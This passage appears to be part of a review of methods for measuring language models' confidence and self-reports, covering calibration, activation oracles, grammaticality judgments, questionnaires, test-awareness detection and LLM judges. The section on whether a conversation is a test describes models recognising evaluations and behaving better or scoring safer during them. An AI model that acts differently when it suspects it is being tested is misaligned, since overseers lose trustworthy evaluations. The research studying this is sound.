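Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, using the probability of each option's letter as the measure of confidence. The largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy fell and calibration became much worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Comparing listed answers seems to be easier than judging whether any of them is right.

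For open-ended questions, "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" had the model write an answer, then asked it whether that answer was true and measured the probability it gave to "True", called P(True). Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples helped, but mainly by improving calibration rather than AUC, which measures how well P(True) separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

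The researchers also tested a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training that makes a model a helpful assistant. It looked badly calibrated, mostly because the training had exaggerated its confidence. Dividing its logits by 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. This shrinks a gap of 5 between two logits to 2, for example, which lowers the favoured answer's probability from 99.3% to 88%.

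Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the effect of chat training on six newer open models. On MMLU, the average calibration error of the option probabilities was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the chat models, rising to 0.22 when the prompt used the chat format. Calibration worsened even though accuracy rose by about five points over the same steps. One likely reason, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), is that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer and so reward confident guessing.

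Asking for confidence directly did not help. The researchers showed each model all four options in turn and asked how likely each was to be right. These are the calibration errors, averaged over the six models:

| Source of the confidence | Base models | Chat models in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Written percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Written label, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.50 |

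A model that wrote "100%" for every option would score 0.75, since three of the four options are wrong. The chat models' written percentages scored close to that.

Part of the problem is that models favour their own answers. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher, depending on the method, when the same answer appeared as the model's own reply instead of in the user's message. For GPT-5.2, the gap was 8 to 22 points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking about it, which improved calibration on all six models.

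### Five scores for an oracle's answer

Activation oracles usually start as chat models, so they could have the same problem. Torrielli and colleagues compared five confidence scores in their experiment with twenty secret words:

- **Answer probability** is the probability that the oracle gave to the word it wrote.
- **Agreement** is the share of the most common word among twenty sampled answers.
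- **Written number** is the oracle's reply when asked, after answering, how confident it is on a scale of 0 to 100.
- **Label probability** comes from a similar question with five permitted replies, from "very low" to "very high". The researchers computed the probability of each label and used that of "very high" as the confidence.
- **Forced choice** uses the winning word's share of the probability among the twenty candidates.

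The table gives the AUC of each score, with its calibration error in brackets. The agreement scores come from sampling at a temperature of 1.0, where the oracle picks each word with the probability it assigned to that word.

| Score | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.84 (0.26) | 0.84 (0.13) | 0.67 (0.04) | 0.91 (0.15) |
| Agreement | 0.83 (0.06) | 0.85 (0.15) | 0.72 (0.18) | 0.89 (0.13) |
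| Written number | 0.52 (0.58) | 0.40 (0.75) | 0.50 (0.78) | 0.53 (0.56) |
| Label probability | 0.81 (0.43) | 0.78 (0.07) | 0.64 (0.18) | 0.81 (0.09) |
| Forced choice | 0.94 (0.08) | 0.94 (0.08) | 0.92 (0.09) | 0.96 (0.13) |

Written confidence numbers separated right answers from wrong ones at about chance level, and on Qwen3.6-27B they were higher on average for wrong answers. Forced-choice confidence separated them best on every oracle, and the more confident half of the forced-choice answers was right at least 90% of the time. Calibration error alone would have been a poor guide to these differences. On Gemma-2-9B, answer probability scored better than forced choice on calibration error but was far worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

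Forced choice has an advantage in this comparison because it is scored on its own answers, which are right more often than the free-text ones. The written number and the label probability are both scores for the same free-text answers, so the gap between them comes from the scores themselves. The gap also doesn't seem to depend on the choice of words. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the secret words and prompts, the label probability had a higher AUC than the written number in at least 98% of the resamples on every oracle.

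### Why the written number fails

The oracles' most likely label was also "very high" on nearly every sample. If they had written out their labels, the replies would have been about as useless as the numbers. But the probability of that label varied. For example, if "very high" has a probability of 90% after a right answer and 60% after a wrong one, the oracle writes "very high" both times, and only someone reading the probabilities can see the difference. A default "no" hides differences in probability in the same way.

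Torrielli and colleagues attribute the high numbers to chat models' tendency to state high confidence whether or not they are right. Models' bias towards their own answers may also have raised the numbers, since the oracle was rating an answer it had just given. But this bias can't explain the gap between numbers and labels, because both questions came after the oracle's own answer.

Asking a model to give its confidence as a number may be especially unreliable. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it used words and in 80% when it chose a number, usually the highest one.

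Even so, the probabilities behind a number can be informative. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) describes using them to average over the digits the model might have written. If the model writes "95" but gives the first digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, the average is 92. With chances of 55% and 45%, the model still writes "95", but the average is 90.5. On each dataset tested, Qwen3-32B's written confidence took at most 12 different values, while the averages took at least 630. The paper found a useful signal in the averages beyond the probability of the answer itself.

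This doesn't always work, and some models' written numbers are informative. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) tested models that sort images of bowel tissue into nine classes. One model's written number had an AUC of about 0.70, slightly better than the score from its class probabilities. Another model, MedGemma, wrote the same number 96% of the time. When all nine classes were among its 20 most likely tokens, its class probabilities ranked its answers worse than chance. They seemed to do better than the written number overall only because of images where one of the classes was missing from those 20 tokens.

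### Agreement between repeated answers

Measuring confidence by agreement among sampled answers requires neither a list of candidates nor access to probabilities. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why this agreement might match accuracy. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the confidence. Base models of all sizes were well calibrated on trivia and mathematics when they answered directly.

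Their explanation starts from the training loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the text that actually follows. Suppose a model gives its top answer 70% of the probability on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. It could lower its loss by moving some probability away from its top answer on all such questions, and training should produce such a simple improvement. But the model can make this adjustment only if it can estimate, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to give that answer.

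The theory therefore gives no reason to expect calibration when a model reasons step by step, because the model may be unable to predict what answer its reasoning will reach. The theory also doesn't cover training with rewards, which replaces the original loss. Both changes often broke calibration in the experiments. In one family of Mistral models, calibration held up fairly well after training on example replies but became much worse after direct preference optimisation.

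An activation oracle is a chat model further trained on example answers, and its training tasks did not include guessing secret words. Nobody could have predicted from the theory how well the agreement among its repeated answers would be calibrated. Calibration depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are. At a temperature of 0.3, the Gemma-2-9B oracle mostly repeated itself and its calibration error was 0.61, compared with 0.04 at 1.75. The Qwen3-8B oracle was best calibrated at 1.0.

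Bauer and colleagues filtered items by answer agreement on the same kind of secret-word task. Without the filter, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. They then drew ten answers for each item and kept only the items where at least eight agreed. This left 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of the answers to those were right.

The filter also discards many right answers. Out of 1,000 items, the oracle would answer about 466 correctly. The filter would keep 194 items, about 183 of them right, and discard about 283 right answers, or about 60% of the total. That may suit an auditor who needs a few reliable findings, but an item that fails the filter could easily have had the right answer.

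Agreement between repeated samples also can't expose a mistake the oracle makes every time. An oracle that answers "the number 10" to every arithmetic problem would always pass the filter. Repeated sampling wouldn't show whether the oracle got its answer from the nearby text instead of the target model's hidden knowledge, either.

### Uncertainty that the written number leaves out

The label probabilities suggest that oracles have some information about their own errors. Two studies looked for such information in the activations of ordinary language models.

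Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a linear probe to predict from a model's activations whether its solution to a math problem was wrong. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe had an AUC of 0.95 on 200 new problems. The AUC was 0.82 for agreement across five answers, 0.72 for P(True) and 0.67 for written confidence. On a five-point scale, the model's written confidence averaged 4.87 for correct solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones.

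They describe this as a model hiding errors it has detected, which goes further than the evidence. The probe learned from 100 problems with known answers, while the model produced its written number without that help. The result for Qwen2.5-3B was also the best among the five models with a separate test, and the others ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. A second analysis of Qwen2.5-3B, with 89 problems, gave 0.80.

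The probe may also have learned to recognise hard problems more than wrong solutions. To check, Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. The probe usually gave the wrong ones a higher error score, but only 13 to 24 problems per model had both right and wrong solutions. When they generated twelve solutions per problem and used the probe to choose one, the chosen solution was right 62% of the time for Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. Much of the probe's success therefore seems to come from telling hard problems from easy ones.

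Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied how such a signal relates to the number the model writes, using three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One probe predicted how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another predicted the confidence it would state. Both worked in Qwen2.5-7B, but their directions in activation space were almost perpendicular. The cosine between them stayed below 0.04, where 0 means perpendicular.

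Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, so this result means only that the probes shared no obvious direction. Confidence and accuracy could still rise and fall together across questions. A second comparison, based on average activations, gave different results depending on the prompt. When the model only rated its confidence, the cosine between the confidence and accuracy directions reached +0.26. When it had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one reply, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. An auditor who asks for an answer and a confidence rating together may therefore get a less reliable rating than one who asks for them separately.

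The researchers then used the first probe to estimate the chance of a right answer and steered the model's activations until its written confidence matched that estimate. On mathematics problems, this cut the calibration error from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5-7B. The steered number is essentially the probe's estimate, so the gain depends on labelled questions to train the probe, and an auditor with a probe could read its estimate directly.

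*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) gives a more favourable account of written confidence. Its experiments traced the number a model writes to information it stores just after its answer, before anyone asks about confidence. That information explained much of the variation in written confidence that the answer's token probabilities did not. The number could reflect a real evaluation of the answer, but it could still be of little use to an auditor if the model almost always writes one near the top of the scale.

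### Choosing a score for an audit

An auditor who can list the possible answers should use forced choice, as Torrielli and colleagues recommend. She can then treat the winning candidate's share as a rough probability that it is correct, if the right answer is on the list.

If she can't make a list but has some labelled cases, she can use them to choose the sampling temperature at which average agreement on those cases equals the share of right answers. Five labelled words were enough to bring the calibration error on the other words close to the best value available. However, each word came from its own target model and supplied 300 samples, so this required five models with known secrets and 1,500 labelled samples.

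An auditor with more labels could instead rescale the answer probability, which needs one answer per question rather than twenty. Torrielli and colleagues found that this worked about as well as agreement when the labelled and new samples covered the same secret words, but was less reliable on new words, which are what an auditor would face. One standard rescaling method cut the error on new words from 0.18 to 0.04 for the Gemma-3-27B oracle, but raised it from 0.07 to 0.10 for Gemma-2-9B.

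If she has neither a list nor labels, the safest confidence score is agreement at a temperature of 1.0. Its calibration error never exceeded 0.18, the lowest maximum of any free-text score. She should still use it mainly to decide which answers to check first, since she can't measure the error on her own model. The experiments also used single-word answers, which are easy to compare. A hidden objective would be described in a differently worded sentence each time, so she would first have to decide which sentences mean the same thing. Nakkiran and colleagues often used a language model to group answers by meaning, and any grouping mistakes would change the confidence score.

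## Questionnaires and direct questions about the model itself

An auditor who can't read a model's activations can still ask the model about itself. Researchers have asked language models whether a sentence sounds right, as linguists ask people, and how well a statement describes them, as psychologists do. They have also asked models whether a conversation is a test.

### Is this sentence grammatical?

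The clearest disagreement between formats is about grammar. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three OpenAI models, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" Half of the 80 sentences broke a grammatical rule. For example, "Gary still perhaps drives to work" has its adverbs in the wrong order. Each model judged every sentence ten times.

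The models answered yes 74.7% of the time and were right 57.2% of the time. None of them beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. Eighty people did about as well as the models on the grammatical sentences and much better on the ungrammatical ones. Dentella and colleagues conclude that the models had not learned the rules and were biased towards answering yes.

The published totals are enough to separate the yes-bias from a lack of sensitivity. Because half of the sentences were grammatical, one can work out how often each model said yes to each kind, and from that the sensitivity measure *d′*:

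| Model | All yes replies | Accuracy | Yes to grammatical | Yes to ungrammatical | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 60.0% | 59.0% | 69% | 51% | 0.47 |
| text-davinci-003 | 89.1% | 55.6% | 95% | 84% | 0.64 |
| ChatGPT | 75.0% | 57.0% | 82% | 68% | 0.45 |

Text-davinci-003 had the strongest yes-bias and also the highest sensitivity. But under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, even a perfectly placed threshold would have raised its accuracy only to about 63%, so the yes-bias hid some information, but not much.

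Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that a speaker can follow the rules of a language without being able to state them. For each sentence, they therefore wrote a partner that differed only in the grammatical feature under test, and compared the probabilities a model gave the two instead of asking it whether the sentence was grammatical. The grammatical version was almost always more probable, except in sentences with several nested clauses, where people also scored below chance. People had accepted a sentence more often when it was more probable relative to its partner, with a correlation of 0.74 for text-davinci-002.

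Hu and colleagues also pointed out that the people and the models had done different tasks. People pressed C for correct or N for not correct, while the models wrote freely and the original researchers sorted the replies afterwards. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the C/N instruction, the yes-bias disappeared in all of them except text-davinci-002. The accuracy of text-davinci-003 stayed near chance, as its low *d′* would predict. Two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, scored higher than people by the original answer key. That key is open to dispute, since 43% of the human participants accepted sentences like the one about Gary.

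Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* why sentence probabilities work for comparing two versions of a sentence but not for judging one sentence alone. The probability of a sentence depends on its meaning as well as its grammar. Suppose a grammatical sentence about an everyday event has a log probability of −30 and its ungrammatical partner −36, while a grammatical sentence about something unusual has −70 and its partner −76. The grammatical version is more probable in both pairs, but no cut-off separates the two grammatical sentences from the two ungrammatical ones. In a test on 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese, probabilities separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences were not compared in pairs, as the theory predicts. Paired comparisons therefore can't be used to answer Dentella and colleagues'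 question, which was about one sentence at a time.

Dentella and colleagues had anticipated the objection that models might not understand the question. They argue that if critics can reject any test that works for people whenever a model fails it, nobody could ever disprove the claim that models have human-like language. This is a fair reply to anyone who makes that claim, but a weaker reply to the narrower claim that a model's probabilities reflect rules the model can't apply when asked.

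The bias towards accepting sentences persisted after the first three models. In *Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024), larger models were still more accurate on grammatical sentences than on ungrammatical ones. The difference grew when the researchers counted only each model's most frequent answer to a sentence, especially for Bard and ChatGPT-3.5. By contrast, GPT-4o readily gave low ratings in a few examples from *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025). On a seven-point scale, it gave 2 to "The price of the tables are on the table" and correctly identified the agreement error. But it gave 6 to "More dogs have been to the park than Charlie has", which sounds fine but doesn't make sense.

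The yes-bias also seems to be weakening outside grammar. The *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* includes medical questions to be answered yes, no or maybe, and newer models lean less towards yes on these. This lowers their accuracy, because yes is the right answer to a disproportionate number of the questions.

### Does the answer come from the model's own probabilities?

The dispute over grammar raises a more general question about what a model's answers show about the model. One way to find out is to compare an answer with the probabilities the model assigns to the next word. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet". The direct method compares the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. The prompted method quotes the same words, asks which word is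 most likely to come next, and compares the same two probabilities after the question. If a model could report its own next-word probabilities perfectly, the two methods would give identical results.

Hu and Levy compared reading a model's probabilities directly with asking it questions. They tested six models on four tasks, which ranged from predicting a word to choosing the better of two sentences. The direct method was nearly always at least as accurate as asking. The further a question was from simple word prediction, the less its results agreed with the direct ones. Hu and Levy read probabilities in both methods, so the lower accuracy came from the questions and not from considering only the model's top reply.

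Hu and Levy also compared two ways of asking models about grammar. One showed a single sentence and asked whether it was good English, yes or no. The other showed a pair of sentences and asked which was better. Every model that could do the task at all was more accurate with pairs. Some of that gain could arise because a bias toward answering "yes" affects the model's answers only when it judges sentences individually. Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure to answer a question about language is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

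A correct answer isn't necessarily a report on the model's own probabilities, either. A model could have learned what counts as good English from grammar books, while the probabilities that guide its writing came from everything else it read. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this on 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. For each of about 1,000 pairs of sentences, they calculated how strongly a model preferred the first one by each method:

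$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{prompted}} = \log P(\text{“1”}) - \log P(\text{“2”})$$

The second formula applies when the prompt lists both sentences and asks for a number. Song and colleagues averaged the results over both orders of the sentences.

Both methods were accurate, but they often disagreed about which pairs were hard. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was around 0.25, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement. If each method picked the right sentence 90% of the time and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 82% of the pairs. A kappa of 0.25 would raise this only to 86.5%.

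The result from 2023 held only for the models below 70 billion parameters, which were more accurate when the researchers compared probabilities. Models with 70 billion or more were more accurate when prompted. Comparing probabilities therefore does not always reveal more knowledge than prompting.

If a model's answers come from inspecting its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities better than they match another model's. Song and colleagues checked this on the 294 pairs where models disagreed most. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities was never above 0.25, and was no higher than the correlation with those of a model that differed only in its random starting point. After they adjusted for how similar each pair of models was, models matched themselves slightly less well than expected. A second experiment on predicting words gave the same result,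 even for nonsense sentences with no right answer.

The comparison with a sibling model may be too strict. Suppose a model's answers have a correlation of 0.25 with its own probabilities, and its probabilities have a correlation of 0.95 with its sibling's. Even if the answers depended only on the model's own probabilities, they would have a correlation of about 0.24 with the sibling's, a difference too small to detect easily. The low correlations are better evidence that, when these models answered questions about grammar, they mostly did not rely on the probabilities they use to write.

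### Agreeing with a statement and with its opposite

Questions about personality and values have no answer key, so researchers look first for consistency. People who answer surveys tend to agree with a statement whatever its content, which is called acquiescence. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate of about 10% for this effect. Researchers can detect it by asking about a statement and its opposite, because nobody should agree with both.

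Röttger and colleagues (2024), among others, had already found that models are sensitive to changes in a prompt. To look for acquiescence in particular, Braun gave five models thousands of two-option questions about legal texts and varied only the wording. The neutral version might ask whether a contract clause was valid or void. Other versions asked "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" These are the results for 3,394 questions in English:

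| Model | Chose the first option ("valid") | Yes to "Do you agree?" | Yes to "Do you disagree?" | Sum of the two yes rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 67% | 59% | 126% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80% | 42% | 78% | 120% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88% | 75% | 53% | 128% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 38% | 92% | 130% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 57% | 98% |

Braun's counts don't support his conclusion that models are biased towards the English word "no" regardless of what it means. For the question with "disagree", he compares the number of "no" replies with the number of times the model chose the second option in the neutral version. But a "no" to that question corresponds to the first option, that the clause is valid. Llama-3.1-8B chose the first option 2,915 times, so it should have answered "no" that many times to be consistent, but it did so only 1,390 times. By this comparison, all five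 models answered "no" to the "disagree" question too rarely.

The neutral version is also a doubtful baseline, because it always listed the same option first and a model may prefer the first option. The last column avoids this problem, since a consistent model's two yes rates would add up to 100%. For four of the models the sum is between 120% and 130%, so they must have said yes to both questions in at least 20% to 30% of cases. This is acquiescence in the ordinary sense, and it is larger than the estimate for people. GPT-4o's total of 98% in English suggests no overall bias, though errors in both directions could have cancelled out. In Polish, the sum was above 100% for all five models, and in German the models differed.

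Models' answers may resemble people's for different reasons. One explanation for acquiescence in people is that they don't like to contradict whoever wrote the survey, but a model could produce the same pattern by handling "disagree" badly. Braun also sent each question separately, so the models couldn't try to stay consistent with earlier answers, which a person filling in a survey usually remembers. His questions were about legal texts, so they test the effect of wording but not whether models describe themselves accurately.

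### Questionnaire answers and behaviour

Even consistent answers may not describe how a model behaves. In 2025 Han and colleagues found that models gave coherent personality profiles that did not predict their choices in behavioural tasks. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked whether the models or the questionnaire caused this mismatch. Most such studies use the Big Five, which measures broad traits such as conscientiousness with items like "I see myself as someone who is cautious". Even in people, broad traits predict particular actions weakly, with correlations rarely above 0.20.

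The alternative was a questionnaire about the task itself, with items such as "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". In people, stated intentions like this correlate with behaviour at about 0.47. Each of 11 models filled in a questionnaire and then did the task in the same conversation. The researchers repeated this about 54 times per model and task, varying the temperature, random seed and system prompt, and checked whether each model's ratings correlated with its behaviour across these runs.

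The specific items predicted behaviour on three of the four tasks, with correlations of 0.67 for honesty about confidence, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for the card game. The correlation for the best Big Five traits was at most 0.07. Of 88 correlations with Big Five traits, three were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and two of those were in the wrong direction. Both questionnaires used rating scales, so the difference came from the content of the items, not the answer format.

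On the fourth task, a test of implicit bias, the correlation was −0.59. When a model stated a stronger intention to sort words without bias, its choices were more stereotyped. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this, because people who try to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern. But an auditor who relied on the questionnaire would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The averages also hide large differences between models, from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

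The positive results are harder to interpret because the questionnaire and the task shared a conversation, so the model could see its own ratings when it began the task. Kocielnik and colleagues found that asking a model to evaluate a policy tends to make the model adopt it. When they moved the questionnaire and the task into separate conversations, the link between ratings and behaviour remained for implicit bias and honesty but collapsed for sycophancy. The questionnaire had apparently influenced sycophantic behaviour instead of revealing a stable tendency. Giving the models personas made their ratings more consistent across conversations but didn't make their behaviour match those ratings.

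Using specific items does not by itself ensure that a questionnaire predicts behaviour. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared how strongly 25 models agreed with statements about four traits with what they did in scenarios built from those statements. The ratings predicted behaviour poorly, and often failed even to show which models had more of a trait than others. Some of the mismatch could be reasonable, since a model might endorse putting other people's perspectives first but advise against it when the other person's view is harmful. The study also collected human judgements of the right course of action in each scenario, and the inconsistencies remained after taking these into account. The study compared different models, whereas Kocielnik and colleagues compared runs of the same model, so a questionnaire could track changes within one model and still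 be useless for ranking several.

### Is this conversation a test?

Developers also want to know whether a model can tell a test from real use, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it. In 2025 Needham and colleagues built a set of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine models which were from tests. The best AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models working as agents. They used the same five questions for every model, chosen because they worked well for GPT-4.1.

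Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, suspected that the best questions differed between models. They wrote or collected 20 questions, each with two possible answers, and used a fifth of their 746 transcripts to find the set of up to five that worked best for each model. A transcript's score was the share of those questions to which the model answered "test". Across 12 models, the AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each company did best. Using only the five older questions would have lowered the AUC by up to 0.08 for some models and made almost no difference for GPT-5.4.

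The wording of a question could reverse a model's answer about the same transcript. Li and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work, and it called at most 5% of them tests when asked about the motivation behind them, but more than 89% when asked where they came from. The two answers don't have to conflict, since a coding task can be useful work and still come from a benchmark, but the measured rate at which a model recognises tests could depend heavily on which question the researcher asked.

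A direct question may also suggest to the model that a conversation could be a test. Li and colleagues therefore report AUC, which doesn't change if this suggestion raises every transcript's score equally. They acknowledge, however, that the effect could be stronger for ambiguous conversations.

A comparison of several methods on transcripts from 2025 found that the methods gave very different estimates of how often models recognised a test. When asked directly, most models called most of the conversations tests, including the real ones. Asking an open-ended question about what the user really wanted, then having a second model check the reply for any mention of testing, produced fewer false alarms but was no more accurate overall. When the models were asked nothing and a judge only read their reasoning, almost every conversation counted as real.

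For all of these questions, the model only reads a transcript and classifies it, and doesn't have to examine itself. Some of the cues it uses have nothing to do with testing. Li and colleagues had six models judge real conversations written by one another, and every judge rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which model wrote a conversation accounted for 11% of the variation in scores, when it should have accounted for none.

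A model's unprompted remarks are closer to a self-report, but how often they mention being tested depends heavily on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of its runs on one set of scheming tests, while models that don't reason in writing mentioned it less than 1% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. The rate also depends on what the judge counts. *Value Leakage* (2026) has the judge use a scale from 1 to 7 and count a remark that the user is probably testing whether the model will comply, even if the model never mentions a formal evaluation.

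Li and colleagues treat the direct question as an upper limit, reasoning that a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. This assumes that models answer honestly, which they say nobody has tested. It also assumes that a question brings out everything the model could use, and Hu and Levy's results on grammar cast doubt on this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) measured a signal inside models alongside their written remarks and found a gap between the two. It also describes an experiment where fine-tuning models on documents about how tests work made them score as safer on safety benchmarks, although the models never mentioned being in a test.

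## Language models as judges

In most open-ended tests, the tested model writes freely, and an LLM judge then answers a closed question about whether the response is correct. The concept-injection studies and the tests of backtracking and confabulation all rely on such judgments. This moves the format problem to the judge, which can lean towards yes, favour whichever option comes first or give nearly everything the same score, just as the tested model can.

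Grading by fixed rules can be worse than grading with a language model. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo first wrote a pattern-matching program to count how often Qwen3-8B recommended walking to the car wash. After six repairs, the program still disagreed with human labels on 62.5% of 32 new test cases, nearly always because it missed a recommendation.

Jo replaced the program with an LLM judge, having decided in advance to accept it only if it agreed with people on at least 95% of cases. It agreed on 62 of 64 (96.9%), though with so few cases the true rate could be as low as 89%. It also agreed with Jo on 20 real replies. The judge was another copy of Qwen3-8B, so it might make the same mistake about the car as the tested model, but this should matter little because it only had to identify what a reply recommended. The judge scored only 82.8% on a harder question, whether a reply gave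 its answer before its reasoning, and Jo dropped that measure.

Reading the replies also revealed a problem that a better grader could not have fixed. In the first run, a length limit cut off 31 replies mid-reasoning. This made longer reasoning appear to help the model avoid the mistake, but the effect disappeared when Jo raised the limit.

### Judges that pass too much

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by students. All 14 then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid, and people checked the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

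Overall accuracy hides this problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that passed 96% of the valid items and caught 25% of the invalid ones would be right 91% of the time, slightly less often than a judge that passed everything (92.5%).

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, more than any other judge, but it also passed the smallest share of the valid feedback, 83.8%. Its sensitivity *d′* is about 1.07, compared with 1.08 for the judge that passed 96% of the valid feedback and caught 25% of the invalid feedback, so it seems to have been stricter but no better at telling valid feedback from invalid.

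Adding more judges helps little if they make the same mistakes. A majority vote of the 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting an item whenever four judges objected raised this to 30.9%, while still accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 between votes in juries that used a single Qwen3 model, so extra votes from the same model added almost no information.

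A judge's leniency also depends on its instructions. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models grade 600 answers to very hard exam questions, with the correct answers supplied. Accepting wrong answers accounted for 81% of the judges' errors with a short prompt and 52% with a long, detailed one, although accuracy barely changed.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

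Suppose a judge passes 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If a model answers 30% of the questions correctly, the judge will pass

$$0.30 \times 0.95 + 0.70 \times 0.40 = 0.565$$

The measured accuracy is 56.5%, almost twice the true figure. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct this with a formula from disease screening. Let *p* be the share of answers that the judge passes, $q_1$ the share of right answers that it passes, and $q_0$ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The true accuracy is then

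$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.565 + 0.60 - 1}{0.60 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.165}{0.55} = 0.30$$

The size of the error depends on the model that the judge is grading:

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 45.5% |
| 30% | 56.5% |
| 50% | 67.5% |
| 90% | 89.5% |

The same lenient judge measures a strong model's accuracy almost exactly but greatly overestimates a weak model's. It also shrinks differences, so a 20-point gap between two models appears as only 11 points. These errors are most serious when accuracy is low, and activation oracles often answer fewer than half of open-ended questions correctly.

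The correction depends on the judge's error rates, which have to be estimated from answers that people have graded. Suppose people grade 200 randomly chosen answers from the model that is right 30% of the time. Even if the judge then grades an unlimited number of other answers, the corrected estimate will have a margin of error of about 11 points. The 200 human grades alone would give a margin of about 6 points, so using this judge would make the estimate less precise.

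Lee and colleagues worked out how accurate a judge must be to be worth using. A judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be right at least 85% of the time before the corrected estimate can beat the human grades used to calibrate it. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, was good enough, but GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

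Reusing one set of judge error rates for every model saves work but can badly distort comparisons between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, where Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. In the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, Gemma was 12.7 points behind. Correcting those verdicts with the same error rates for both models widened the gap to 33 points.

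The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and the correction magnified the difference. A more cautious method starts from human grades for each model and uses the judge only to refine them. It put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model and making weaker claims when those rates are high or differ between the models.

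### Scores on a scale

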